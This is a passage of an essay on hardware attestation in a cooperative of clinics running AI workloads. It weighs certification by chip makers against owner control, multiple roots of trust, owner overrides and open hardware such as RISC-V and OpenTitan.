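Suppose a health insurer decides to pay clinics for AI-assisted work only if it is done on attested machines. Clinic 31 has a carefully maintained appliance with a kernel that its own technician compiled, but no approved authority has certified the board, so the clinic loses the income however secure its machine is. Its competitor runs a neglected machine with the right certificate and gets paid. The chip's maker can later raise its licence fee or end support, and the clinics will have to accept that or buy new hardware.

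Something similar has already happened on phones. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones, supports hardware attestation, so the phone can prove exactly which system is running. Some banking apps still reject it because they rely on a Google service whose policy is to approve only systems Google has certified.

The strongest reply is to let the owners choose the reference values. The cooperative's members can then vote to approve clinic 31's kernel without any chip maker's agreement. This doesn't cover firmware, which the maker still controls, or help a clinic that loses the vote.

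Schoen proposed a stronger remedy, an "owner override" that would let owners make their machines report whatever they chose. It would restore the owner's control completely, but it would also let the owner of clinic 23 run one model and report another, which is what clinic 9 needs to rule out. The clinics can't have both the override and reliable evidence about one another's machines, but they can limit what the evidence is used for.

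Accepting several roots of trust reduces any one company's power. If three of the six protected servers use Intel processors and three use AMD, the network keeps half its capacity when either company withdraws support. For ordinary appliances, the cooperative could also accept its own certificate, issued after two witnesses have inspected the machine. But each additional root gives attackers another target. If each of three makers has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking a usable key in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. All six servers use NVIDIA GPUs, so the cooperative has only one root to accept for the GPU evidence.

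Open hardware is the slowest remedy. The newsletter suggests open firmware and RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone can use without a licence. Neither automatically removes the gatekeeper. A RISC-V chipmaker can still keep the rest of its design secret and control the certificates just as Intel does. OpenTitan comes closer to what the critics want because it lets a new owner decide which software the chip accepts, but a manufacturer still has to certify each chip.

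For a voluntary network, the replies justify requiring attestation when one member's machine handles another's data. They are much weaker when an insurer or a regulator requires it, because a clinic can leave a cooperative more easily than it can leave the health system. Any such rule should accept evidence from more than one maker and give owners a way to get their own software approved. The membership agreement should also guarantee that a suspended clinic can keep using its own appliance.
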